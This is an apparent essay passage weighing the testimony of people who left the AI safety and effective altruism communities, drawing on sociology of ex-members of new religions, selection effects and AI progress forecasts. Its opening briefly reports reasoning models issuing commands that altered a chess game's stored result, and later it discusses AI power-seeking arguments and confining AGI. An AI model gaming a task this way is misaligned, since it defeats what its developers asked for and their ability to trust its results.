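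Some of the arguments still hold when restated in the writer's preferred language. Instead of saying that reasoning models hacked a chess program, for example, the writer would say that someone gave a fitted model a chess task and the model produced commands that changed the stored result of the game. That wording no longer suggests a scheming mind, but the developers still got something they didn't ask for. Carlsmith's argument depends on what systems do, so it doesn't need words such as "want". Grace makes a more careful version of the writer's objection when she asks what "goal-directed" means, so insiders know it well.

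The second mistake concerned motives. The writer already had interesting, well-paid and respected work that lacked only "cosmic significance", which AI safety offered. This testimony helps explain why the cause appeals to people with technical skills, who are also the people it most needs. It also explains why someone might believe in the danger too readily, though the belief's appeal doesn't make it false.

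The third mistake was that effective altruists often count possible future lives in powers of ten, such as 10³⁰, but state probabilities as percentages. A probability with thirty zeros after the decimal point looks absurd as a percentage, so people choose something like 0.1 percent instead, and multiplying that by the number of lives gives an enormous result. The writer thought there was a good case that AI safety work had less than a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of being effective, though the draft defending this number was very rough.

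The general warning is sound, and insiders had discussed it since at least 2007, when Yudkowsky named a version of the problem "Pascal's mugging". But the writer's figure of 10⁻⁵⁰ is too low. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the argument for this figure is wrong, and that if it is wrong, AI safety work has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. The overall chance is then at least 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹², which is 10³⁸ times larger. Hardly anyone predicts the future of technology reliably enough to justify a probability as small as 10⁻⁵⁰.

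A commenter also pointed out that the case for AI safety doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future people, because on most moral views extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time. The commenter rejected the argument from future lives entirely but still counted many AI safety projects among the top priorities.

### A reader of Bostrom who discovered David Deutsch

Another lapsed sympathizer read *Superintelligence* when it came out and was convinced for about ten years that AI was humanity's greatest threat. This reader had adopted the views of rationalists and effective altruists "almost by default", then changed position because of the physicist David Deutsch's writings on knowledge. Brett Hall's video series criticizing *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, later supplied many of the reader's examples.

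In Deutsch's account, a person is a "universal explainer", able to create explanations that past data didn't contain. Darwin didn't derive evolution from measurements of beaks. The reader draws several conclusions:

- Language models only recombine what is in their training data, so making them larger won't turn them into minds.
- Nobody understands how people create explanations, so nobody can program a machine to do it.
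- A real AGI would be a person. Because moral progress depends on better explanations, it should also be morally better than we are.
- Nobody can forecast the growth of knowledge. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that anyone who could predict a future discovery would already have made it.

Popper's argument shows that nobody can know the content of a discovery in advance, but people can often still predict the pace of progress. A publisher can't say what next year's physics papers will contain, but can estimate how many there will be. The reader also makes forecasts, including that AI won't cause long-term unemployment and that the future will probably be richer and healthier. If forecasting were impossible in principle, these predictions and those in *AI 2027* would be equally worthless.

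The claim that people must understand an ability before they can build it is also doubtful. Evolution produced human creativity without anyone understanding it, and developers can't explain many of the things they train language models to do. As for recombining old data, the International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, so the AI systems that reached gold level in July 2025 had to find proofs for problems they hadn't seen. A follower of Deutsch could answer that proving a given statement isn't the same as inventing a new theory. But Carlsmith's argument only requires systems that outperform people at tasks such as science and strategy, whether or not they count as universal explainers.

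The moral argument confuses understanding with caring. A successful con artist may understand trust better than the victims do. *Superintelligence* itself argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and the reader doesn't explain why that argument fails. Goertzel expressed a similar hope in 2010, that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds, but said he wasn't certain.

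Of the objections in these accounts, the one based on Deutsch's theory of knowledge is the least familiar inside the community, and neither Grace nor Garfinkel relies on it. It also got a poor hearing. A commenter noticed that the reader had used a language model to write the post, and a long exchange followed about whether AI-assisted prose puts people off and which grammar checker is best.

### Valentine and the fear of the apocalypse

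Valentine, a writer on LessWrong, had been trying to save the world for about a decade when he cofounded CFAR in 2012. He left in 2018. Two years later he concluded that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug", and he tried to quit all at once.

In *Here's the exit*, a post from November 2022, he offered other people a way out. In his account, a person carries some old pain and learns to avoid it by thinking hard about something else. AI risk suits this well, he argued, because it is frightening, complicated and never finished. Fear prompts more thinking, which turns up more reasons for fear, and the original pain remains. He remembered a time when even the question of how CFAR should deal with garbage at its workshops seemed to bear on humanity's survival.

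He proposed using a racing heart as a test. It prepares the body for dangers that require action within minutes, he argued, so someone whose heart races over something years away is reacting to an illusion, even if the danger itself is real. He advised people to stop strategizing, notice the fear in their bodies, and return to the problem only once they were "sober". He stressed repeatedly that he wasn't denying AI risk.

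A commenter tested the rule with a counterexample in which you are locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit combination lock, and trying all 100,000 combinations at one per second takes about 28 hours. Urgency is appropriate because you must start soon to survive, though not within minutes. Another commenter answered that a pounding heart wouldn't help you enter the digits. The rule seems right about panic, but it doesn't show that a calm person would work less hard or worry less about AI.

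Several readers said the description didn't fit them at all. One wrote that he felt nothing like it and still expected AGI to wipe out humanity. Another recognized the pattern from their own past and would have welcomed the advice, but still thought AI might kill everyone. A third sometimes wondered whether the whole community was a shared mental illness, but found that the calmer they were, the healthier it felt to acknowledge AI risk.

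These replies suggest that many people's belief doesn't depend on their fear. But they come from people who were still reading LessWrong. Anyone who calmed down, stopped believing and stopped visiting the site wouldn't have replied.

Valentine's critics disliked his certainty more than his observation. The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that fear often leads rationalists to make bad decisions, but he thought people could do good work while gradually dealing with their fear. A longer review accused Valentine of assuming that everyone shared his former problem and of dismissing disagreement in advance as a symptom.

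Insiders were already familiar with this observation. Anna Salamon, another CFAR cofounder, had written about her conversations over twelve years with hundreds of people who were starting to take the arguments seriously. She thought the experience was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some people no longer knew whether they were allowed to buy a cup of hot cocoa, since the money could go toward something important. Valentine's post drew 178 comments, more than most of his posts, so this objection did not go unheard.

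### How organizers recruited students

*The sad decline of effective altruism* is an essay by an early donor who helped run a university group in the mid-2010s. The donor joined to fight global poverty and never mentions having believed in AI existential risk, so the essay isn't evidence of lost conviction about AI, but it does include a specific story about recruitment.

In 2016 the organizer and a colleague had a video call with a representative of the Local Effective Altruism Network, which advised student groups and has been inactive since 2020. The representative recommended teaching students to tie their self-worth to how much they contributed to the movement, in order to produce "life-long effective altruists". The organizer had become friends with several of these students and found the suggestion repugnant.

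If many groups had followed this advice, their members' agreement would be weaker evidence, because students who need a group's approval are less likely to say it is wrong. Those who disagreed might have stayed and kept quiet. But the story concerns one adviser, and the organizer ignored the advice. The story is also about effective altruism in general, at a time when AI was a smaller part of it.

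The essay also accuses CFAR's staff of manipulating workshop participants into fearing AI. The organizer attributes the accusation to CFAR employees and doesn't claim to have seen the manipulation. Sempere quoted a similar accusation from a CFAR cofounder, who may have been Valentine, so the three apparent witnesses could be the same person.

A commenter replied that most of effective altruism's money still appears to go to global health and animal welfare. The largest AI grant they found went to a Georgetown University research center that advises policymakers on emerging technology, a fairly conventional use of money. Another reader, who had read *Superintelligence* when it came out and now works in AI robotics, sided with the organizer. They were open to changing their mind, but thought that extending trend lines wasn't enough to support such extraordinary claims.

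### Four years of not deciding

Most people who find the arguments unconvincing drop out without recording why. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* is a rare record of someone who kept almost dropping out. A data scientist in Finland joined her university's effective altruism club in 2018, just after finishing a computer science degree, and in 2022 she was still unsure what she thought about AI risk.

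She had been trained to see AI as "just statistics and programming". The dangers her professors discussed were biased data, surveillance and lost jobs. When a philosophy student recommended Paul Christiano's work, she found "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and thought it listed ordinary good practice, which companies would adopt anyway for their own reasons. She borrowed *Superintelligence*, got bored and returned it. At the next meeting she said she would worry about military drones instead, and as far as she remembers, nobody questioned this.

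She then found a series of reasons not to decide:

- She didn't know enough to have an opinion. This was true, but she could have read more.
- She wasn't talented enough to work on the problem, so her opinion didn't matter. A podcast from 80,000 Hours seemed to confirm that she would need a doctorate from a particular group at a top university. Another student heard the same passage and concluded that motivation was enough.
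- "AI" meant something different in effective altruism from what it meant at her job, so her professional knowledge didn't apply. She gave this up when she saw an advertisement for an AI safety bootcamp that taught the skills she used every day.
- Other dangers, such as engineered diseases, were more likely.

The last excuse led her to notice that she considered existential risks likely only in fields she knew nothing about. Perhaps some biologists privately doubted the danger from engineered diseases, as she did the danger from AI, and each group stayed polite about the other's subject. This resembles Garfinkel's point about dangers that nobody can analyze, except that here the specialists may have an analysis they aren't sharing.

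Her story doesn't fit Trammell's model, in which unconvinced people leave. She stopped engaging with the argument several times but stayed in the group, because she liked its members and agreed with its approach to charity. She had decided not to be the one to complain about other people's work on AI. She thinks if she had known in 2019 how seriously the movement's leaders took AI risk, she might have concluded that effective altruism wasn't for her.

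Eventually she read *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and took an online course. None of this gave her a settled opinion. She found it hard to say what she thought to people whose reasoning she couldn't follow, and she realized she was afraid of concluding that AI risk didn't matter. Someone in her position never raises an objection. An outsider would probably count her as a believer, since she was helping to run the local movement.

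### Disagreements about values

Some of these critics could accept every factual claim in the case for AI risk and still want something different from what the community wants. Goertzel pointed out that people die every day of diseases that advanced AI might cure. He saw holding back beneficial AI over speculative fears as a way of killing people's grandmothers.

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If AGI would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean losing 60 million people it could have saved. To save as many of the people now alive, on average, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points (60 million / 8 billion). If AGI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction.

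This disagreement is partly about facts. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with a list of what the two had in common. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, thought they both considered involuntary death bad and avoidable with the right technology. They could still disagree about how much a delay would reduce the risk. Someone who gives unborn generations no weight and someone who gives them a great deal would disagree even if they settled that question.

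Deutsch's follower objects to trying to control AGI at all, arguing that if a real AGI is a person, it should have property rights and freedom from confinement, and that imprisoning it is the surest way to make it an enemy. This is a serious moral point, but it doesn't remove the danger, since people have rights and still fight wars and commit crimes. If AGI systems will have strong moral claims, there is even more reason to find out what they will want before building millions of them.

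Another former member worried about the treatment of AI systems but left mainly because they came to believe that many rationalists and effective altruists really wanted money, power and a very long life. At two of the community's gatherings, people mostly admitted this when pressed. A woman the writer met through a dating app thought AI was dangerous and likely to worsen inequality, but wanted a job at Anthropic to secure her own share of the future. The writer left the community's group chats and ended many friendships.

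This writer still considers AI misalignment a very serious risk and blames the community for encouraging a race with China that leaves no time to be careful. A departure like this wouldn't raise the average p(doom) of those who remain, and might lower it. Such a departure fits Hirschman's account of who leaves first.

A commenter replied that most effective altruists work on causes other than AI, nearly all of them for low salaries. That may well be true, but the complaint was about the people who work on AI. A better answer would be that the writer's evidence is a few conversations, and that someone can want both to earn a good salary and to prevent a disaster. Neither answer would help much if a person no longer trusts their friends.

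### How predictions of slow progress have turned out

Taylor saw no good technical reason to expect AGI soon, the mathematician thought the "pre-driven car" would be a good guide to future AI, and Deutsch's follower expected AI to automate only narrow mental tasks. They didn't all give dates, but a reader who believed any of them would have expected less progress in AI than has happened.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, a November 2026 METR report, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete by how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model finishes half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10),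 though the pace may not last.

Most of METR's tasks involve software, so they don't show that AI can do everything a person can. But work that would take a skilled programmer more than three eight-hour days isn't a narrow task, and nobody wrote rules for each step of it. METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization, and are improving at work that is hard to score.

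One participant in the 2019 discussion of Taylor's post admitted six years later to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. This person wrote that the boosters of 2019, whatever their incentives, were right that people underrated AI. Taylor's point about incentives could still be correct, because people can have bad reasons for saying something true. But readers who had used it to dismiss forecasts of short timelines would have moved further from the truth.

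Insiders underestimated progress too. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, which put AGI around the 2050s. That no longer seems plausible, and by 2022 Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040. *Updating my AI timelines* is a forecaster's account of doubting his own model, which predicted human-level language models by 2030, because he expected language models to struggle with a certain type of problem. After using ChatGPT and other models, he decided that such problems weren't a strong barrier and that he should perhaps have trusted his model. A separate model of his put the median date for transformative AI at 2037.

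Opinion on AI timelines has also swung back and forth. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says forecasts shortened in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then lengthened later that year to beyond where they had started. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* noted that "short" timelines had once meant decades, but some people now considered even one decade long. A skeptic writing in late 2025 could reasonably have felt that opinion was moving their way.

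Some predictions are still open. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes one that will be easy to check, and a commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. METR's results make the post's prediction look less likely but don't refute it, since a model can finish long software tasks and still do worse than a person at other work.

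*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* predicts a financial crash many times larger than the collapse of FTX, and expresses the hope that it will make effective altruists reconsider their beliefs about AGI. Such a crash would mainly show that investors had expected too much profit too soon. Internet companies' shares collapsed in 2000, for example, but the internet kept growing.

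Goertzel's forecast has held up better than the others. He expected AI to approach human abilities gradually, with early systems that researchers could study, and so far that is roughly what has happened. He was also the only one of these critics to forecast the course of progress rather than its limits. Rapid progress removes one of the most common reasons for putting off the question of whether AI systems will seek power, though it doesn't show that they will. It also doesn't refute what the other critics wrote about motives, fear or the rights of artificial minds.

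## How far the testimony of people who left can be trusted

People who publish their reasons for leaving the AI safety community are a small and unusual part of those who leave. Selection can therefore operate twice, first on who leaves and then on which leavers write about it. Anyone who discounts insiders' agreement because doubters have left should also consider which of those doubters publish their views. Nobody has measured this second selection effect in AI safety, but sociologists of religion have argued about it since the 1970s, mostly over people who left small, demanding new religions.

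### The ones who go quietly

Researchers usually find only the ex-members who are willing to be found. Introvigne (1999), in *Defectors, Ordinary Leavetakers and Apostates*, avoided this problem by using membership records. New Acropolis, an esoteric movement that calls itself a school of philosophy, has to keep records of the fees its French members pay, and it let him use them. The records listed 530 people who had stopped paying between January 1986 and April 1997. He mailed a questionnaire to all of them. The post office returned 236, and 120 of the 294 people who had presumably received one replied.

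A French parliamentary report listed New Acropolis as a cult in 1996, and critics accused it of fascism. Yet 65 percent of the former members surveyed said they had left mainly because the experience, though interesting, had lasted long enough. About 67 percent still thought it was an interesting path, but not theirs, and 18 percent regretted leaving. Only 12 percent called it a dangerous cult or said it spread false ideas. In a later article for Bitter Winter, Introvigne classed 14 of the 120 respondents as "apostates", people who turn against the group they left.

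The public is most likely to hear from those 14. If half of them gave interviews and only 2 percent of the other 106 did, about nine ex-members would speak publicly, and seven of them would be hostile.

The survey got no answer from 77 percent of the leavers. Introvigne directs a research center that French opponents of cults consider too friendly to them, so angry ex-members may have thrown his letter away. If apostates were half as likely to reply as other leavers, their true share would be about 21 percent. But he points out that apostates are also unusually eager to be heard. If they were twice as likely to reply, their share would be about 6 percent, and under either assumption most people who left were not actively opposing the group.

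The sociologist Stuart Wright reached a similar result using a different method. He interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement or the Children of God, and compared them with 45 current members. He found the leavers partly through posters and newspaper advertisements at universities in the northeastern United States. When asked how they felt about their time in the group, 67 percent of the leavers chose "wiser for the experience", 9 percent "duped" or "brainwashed", and 7 percent "angry". People who answer advertisements aren't a random sample, and Wright noted that for a few of them "wiser" was a way of salvaging something from what they considered a mistake.

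If AI safety is similar, published accounts make leavers look angrier than they are, and may also make them look more certain. The Finnish data scientist who spent four years undecided is probably closer to the typical doubter than anyone who has written a manifesto. She wrote about her indecision only because it had begun to interest her.

### How the manner of leaving colors the story

In the 1970s, some parents hired "deprogrammers" to take their adult children out of a new religion, sometimes by force, and argue them out of its beliefs. *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members* (Kent and Swanson, 2017) describes how Linda Epstein, a 19-year-old Hare Krishna, was led by her father in 1975 into a hotel room where deprogrammers were about to begin. After three nights, she signed a prepared statement that she would have killed her parents if the movement's leaders had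 ordered it. She rejoined the movement that December and later said she had signed under duress.

Trudy Solomon surveyed about 100 former members of the Unification Church and found that those who had more contact with deprogrammers and other opponents of cults were more hostile to the church and more likely to explain their membership as brainwashing. *Reconstructing the "Cult" Experience* (1986), by James R. Lewis, found the same pattern among 154 former members of controversial movements. In *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts*, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied 66 people who had left the church an average of 3.8 years earlier. He found that most remained notably loyal to the sect and its beliefs, but those who had gone through deprogramming thought worse of it.

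The New Acropolis survey has the most lopsided numbers. About ten respondents said that anti-cult organizations played a part in their decision to leave. According to the percentages in Bitter Winter, nine of the ten called the movement a cult and eight said it had brainwashed them. The article contrasts this with 10.3 and 6.7 percent "of the others", but in the original paper those figures are for the whole sample. Of the 110 respondents outside that group of ten, about three called the movement a cult and none complained of brainwashing.

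People who were already angry had more reason to look for the anti-cult groups, so the groups may not have taught them to be angry. The groups may also have told them true things about the movement. Deprogramming is slightly better evidence of persuasion because the ex-members didn't choose it, though parents may have been most willing to pay for it when a movement was treating their child badly.

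The sociologist Marybeth Ayella, whom Kent and Swanson quote, concluded that accounts of joining and leaving a group depend heavily on whom the teller now spends time with, and that this applies to members as much as to leavers. Someone who leaves AI safety for a circle that considers the subject hype will learn to describe their past in that circle's terms, while a colleague who stays will keep describing theirs in the language of LessWrong.

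### The quarrel over ex-members' word

Bryan Wilson, an Oxford sociologist who studied sects for forty years, wrote the best-known case for caution. In his account, an ex-member has to explain both a sudden conversion and an equally sudden change of heart, which is embarrassing. The ex-member can explain both with an "atrocity story", in which the group used deceit or pressure on someone vulnerable, who was therefore not to blame for joining. Newspapers like such stories and sometimes pay for them.

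In 1990, Wilson advised researchers to use this testimony with "circumspection". Four years later, in *Apostates and New Religious Movements*, he wrote that neither a researcher nor a court "can readily regard the apostate as a creditable or reliable source of evidence". That is a good deal stronger, and his argument doesn't support the change. He shows that ex-members have a motive to embellish, but so do current members, who also have a conversion to justify. (A publisher belonging to the Church of Scientology, which had many vocal ex-members, issued his statement as a pamphlet.)

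In 1979 David Bromley and two colleagues wrote that it didn't matter for their purposes whether atrocity stories were true, because they were studying how people used the stories to justify action against a group. Bromley later defined an apostate by role, as someone who joins an organized opposition and supplies it with testimony. How people use testimony is a reasonable subject for a sociologist, but studying it doesn't help a reader find out what happened inside the group.

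Other scholars at first didn't ask whether former members' stories were true, then came to assume they were false. Kent and Swanson describe a 1993 study of the Church Universal and Triumphant. Two sociologists who observed the researchers said that nobody on the team showed any interest in interviewing people who had left. At the very end of the study, a few of the researchers met about 30 former members by accident, but didn't investigate their allegations.

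The psychologist Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi wrote the angriest reply, *Dear Colleagues*. In March 1995, members of the Japanese movement Aum Shinrikyo released poison gas on the Tokyo subway. That May, four Americans, two of them scholars of new religions, flew to Japan to defend the movement and reportedly said that Aum could not have made the gas. Aum had in fact made it, and had been killing people for years. *Dear Colleagues* argued that the mistake was part of a pattern. Beit-Hallahmi wrote that ever since the deaths at Jonestown in 1978, ex-members' statements had proved more accurate than those of scholars, and that in every disaster the accusations of hostile outsiders had been "closer to reality than any other accounts".

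Beit-Hallahmi's list, which includes Jonestown, the Branch Davidians, the Solar Temple and Heaven's Gate, contains only catastrophes, so it leaves out any groups whose ex-members made similar accusations and were wrong. If ex-members accused 100 groups of hiding something terrible and were right about ten, an observer who looked only at those ten would find that the accusers were right every time. Beit-Hallahmi does refute the view that ex-members' testimony is worthless, since researchers who ignored it missed things that people had told them plainly. But his cases can't show how often such testimony is right.

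He also found it strange that scholars of new religions agreed so completely on such a thorny subject, and compared them to the dog that didn't bark. The same suspicion could apply to any close-knit field. He cited a confidential 1989 memo in which a researcher described asking the Unification Church whether several movements might jointly fund research on new religions.

Kent and Swanson offer a more careful defense, though they have a stake in it too, since Kent's colleagues had criticized him for relying on ex-members. They reexamine the 1875 memoir of Ann-Eliza Young, who had been one of the Mormon leader Brigham Young's wives. Skeptics had cited her book as a typical atrocity story. She accused him of sending poor migrants across the plains with handcarts and too little food. A modern historian found that at least 220 of them died in 1856, and agreed with her that it was the worst blunder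 of Brigham Young's career. Another supposed ex-member's book from the same period, Maria Monk's account of life in a convent, was fiction, but sociologists who didn't check thought the two books were alike. Kent and Swanson also examined two court cases between ex-members and their former groups, and concluded that most of what the ex-members said was credible while current members often lied.

The sociologist Robert Balch lived with a UFO group in the 1970s and later gave talks defending it against charges of mind control. He didn't see how much pressure its leaders had put on members to conform until he interviewed people who had left, whose accounts helped him notice the evidence when he went back to his own notes.

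### Former communists and ex-communists

In a 1953 essay, Hannah Arendt divided Americans who had broken with the Communist Party into two kinds. The party had been an important part of the lives of "former communists", but when they left they found other things to do and didn't look for a new faith. "Ex-communists" kept communism at the center of their lives after they turned against it. They made a career of the break, and their past was their main qualification.

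Arendt was much more worried about the ex-communists. She thought they had changed sides but kept the party's habits of mind, including its division of the world into two camps. They also claimed that only someone who had been inside could understand the enemy, which gave them a reason to dismiss everyone else's judgment. In 1915, the German philosopher Max Scheler had described a similar type, the apostate, who is occupied less with the new belief than with fighting the old one. Kent and Swanson point out that Scheler didn't say whether such a person's allegations are true.

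Whittaker Chambers, the most famous of Arendt's ex-communists, accused Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, of passing him secret papers. Chambers had every trait that made Arendt uneasy, but he also had documents, some typed on a typewriter that had belonged to the Hiss family. A jury convicted Hiss of perjury in 1950, and most historians now think he was a spy. Chambers also believed that the West was losing a spiritual war because it had abandoned God. The documents could not settle that, and his being right about Hiss is hardly a reason to believe it.

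By Arendt's test, most of the people who have written about losing faith in AI safety are former members in the ordinary sense. Ben Goertzel kept building AI. The mathematician, the organizer of the student group and the reader of David Deutsch each wrote an essay about it while earning a living from something else. But people who left and now criticize the community in print every week would have to give up much of their work if they decided that their old colleagues were right.

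### A field in which most specialists believe

Philosophy of religion has a similar problem with the people who stay. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, about 15 percent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned toward theism, compared with about 72 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion. The 2020 survey again found a wide gap, with theists making up about 19 percent of all philosophers.

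Selection alone could explain the 2009 figures if theists were about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to choose philosophy of religion. That is easy to imagine, since few atheists want to spend their careers on arguments for God's existence.

Helen De Cruz, a philosopher, asked specialists in the philosophy of religion how their beliefs and their work had affected each other. Most of the religious ones had believed before they took up the subject, and for many of them faith was a reason to take it up. Of those who had since changed their minds, more had moved away from theism than toward it. So the majority's belief seems to owe little to the arguments, which may even have weakened it.

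When most people in a field start out as believers, more people can lose their belief than acquire it, so comparing the number of conversions in each direction can mislead. Suppose 75 of 100 specialists enter a field as theists. If ten of them lose their faith and four of the other 25 become theists, more than twice as many people have moved away from theism as toward it. But only 13 percent of the theists changed their minds, compared with 16 percent of the others. By these rates, the evidence in this example slightly favors theism.

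In a community where nearly everyone is worried about AI, most changes of mind will be toward less worry, even if the arguments for worry are good. A long list of people who stopped worrying is therefore no sign that the case is weak. To judge the case from changes of mind, an observer would also need to know how many people were worried to begin with, and how many skeptics became worried after studying the subject.

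De Cruz could question philosophers of religion who had changed their minds, because a tenured philosopher who stops believing in God can go on teaching the subject. A survey of AI safety researchers would often miss people who had stopped believing in the risk, because they would already have left.

### Where the comparison with religion fails

The strict new religions controlled where members lived, whom they married and what they did with their money, while a MATS fellow shares housing with colleagues for twelve weeks. The AI safety community has plenty of social pressure, but a researcher who quits can usually find a well-paid job in the same city and keep many of the same friends. Some people who left cults were locked in hotel rooms until they signed something, and this kind of exit most clearly made testimony about cults unreliable. It doesn't happen to people who leave AI safety.

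Former cult members can report things that only insiders could have seen, such as Aum's chemical plant at work. People who left AI safety are mostly not witnesses in this sense, since working at MIRI gives a person no special knowledge of whether a capable AI system would seek power. They do have inside knowledge of how the community recruits, whom it listens to and which doubts people admit only in private, and Wilson's and Beit-Hallahmi's arguments both apply to their testimony on those subjects.

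Claims about AI are also easier to check than those of New Acropolis, because AI is changing quickly and in public. A member of New Acropolis can't look up whether humanity is closer to a higher collective consciousness, but if someone left AI safety because they expected slow progress, anyone can compare that prediction with what AI systems now do. The central question about existential risk is harder to check, since the lack of a catastrophe so far is compatible with both views, but many of the steps toward one can be tested.

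### What a reader can check

How much trust a leaver needs depends on what they say. An argument needs none. Deutsch's theory of knowledge is as good or bad in the hands of a disillusioned rationalist as in anyone else's, and a reader who spends time on the leaver's motives could have spent it on the argument. Documents and dates need a little effort. Motives and atmosphere are the hard part, as some claims from former members show:

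| Claim | How someone could check it | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| By October 2010, nobody had written out a clear argument for Goertzel's "Scary Idea" | Read what the Singularity Institute had published by then | What counts as clear |
| In 2016, an adviser told organizers to tie students' self-worth to the movement | Ask the colleague who was also on the call | Whether the adviser meant it as the organizer took it |
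| Valentine used fear of the apocalypse like a drug | Nobody else can observe this directly | Nearly all of it |
| Many insiders really want money, power and a very long life | Ask other people who were at the same gatherings | What those insiders meant, and how typical they were |

Valentine is the best authority on his own fear, but a much weaker one on everyone else's. Many testimonies about atmosphere go wrong because someone accurately describes how a place affected them, then assumes it affected the others in the same way.

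Claims about atmosphere can still be corroborated. If several people who never met describe the same pressure, that is fairly good evidence of it. The evidence is much weaker if they read one another's posts first, because they may have borrowed the description. An anonymous survey of everyone who passed through a program in a given year would be better than either, and would also reach people who left quietly. It would require a full list of names, which Introvigne had and most fellowships presumably have.

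### Who gains from leaving and who gains from staying

Some people who leave AI safety go on to build or sell AI. They then have a financial reason to think it safe, and a personal one, since hardly anyone wants to believe that their job endangers the world. Others write for readers or subscribers who came for the story of their break with the community. These writers can admit to small mistakes, but they would risk losing their audience if they concluded that the community was right about the main issue.

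People who stay have the same kinds of interests at stake as people who leave. Their salaries often come from funders who consider the risk serious, their friends work on it, and their skills may be worth less elsewhere. A 35-year-old researcher who has spent a decade on alignment would lose a lot by concluding that the work was unnecessary. These interests are harder to see than a leaver's because another year at the same nonprofit doesn't make people ask about motives the way a new job at an AI company does.

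Dates can help show whether a financial interest shaped someone's views. If someone wrote down their doubts a year before an AI company hired them, the salary probably didn't cause the doubts, though the hope of one might have. Goertzel already had an AI company when he worked with the Singularity Institute, so his business interest may help explain why he doesn't seem to have shared its fears.

A stake in the conclusion weakens a person's testimony but doesn't make it worthless. Suppose a person who now sells AI would call the danger exaggerated 90 percent of the time if it were exaggerated, and 60 percent of the time if it were not. Their saying so has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which makes it weak evidence. Now suppose a person whose salary depends on the danger being taken seriously would call it exaggerated 30 percent of the time if it were, and 5 percent of the time if it were not.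 This person is less likely to say so, but their saying it is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 6.

By this reasoning, the most informative testimony comes from people who say things that are awkward for someone in their position. One is the former member who broke with friends over their ambitions but still considers misaligned AI a very serious risk. Ben Garfinkel is a less clear example. He put the risk at 1 percent or less while working in the field, but he now directs one of its better-known institutes, so giving a low estimate is evidently less awkward for an insider than it might seem, provided they still think the work is worth doing.
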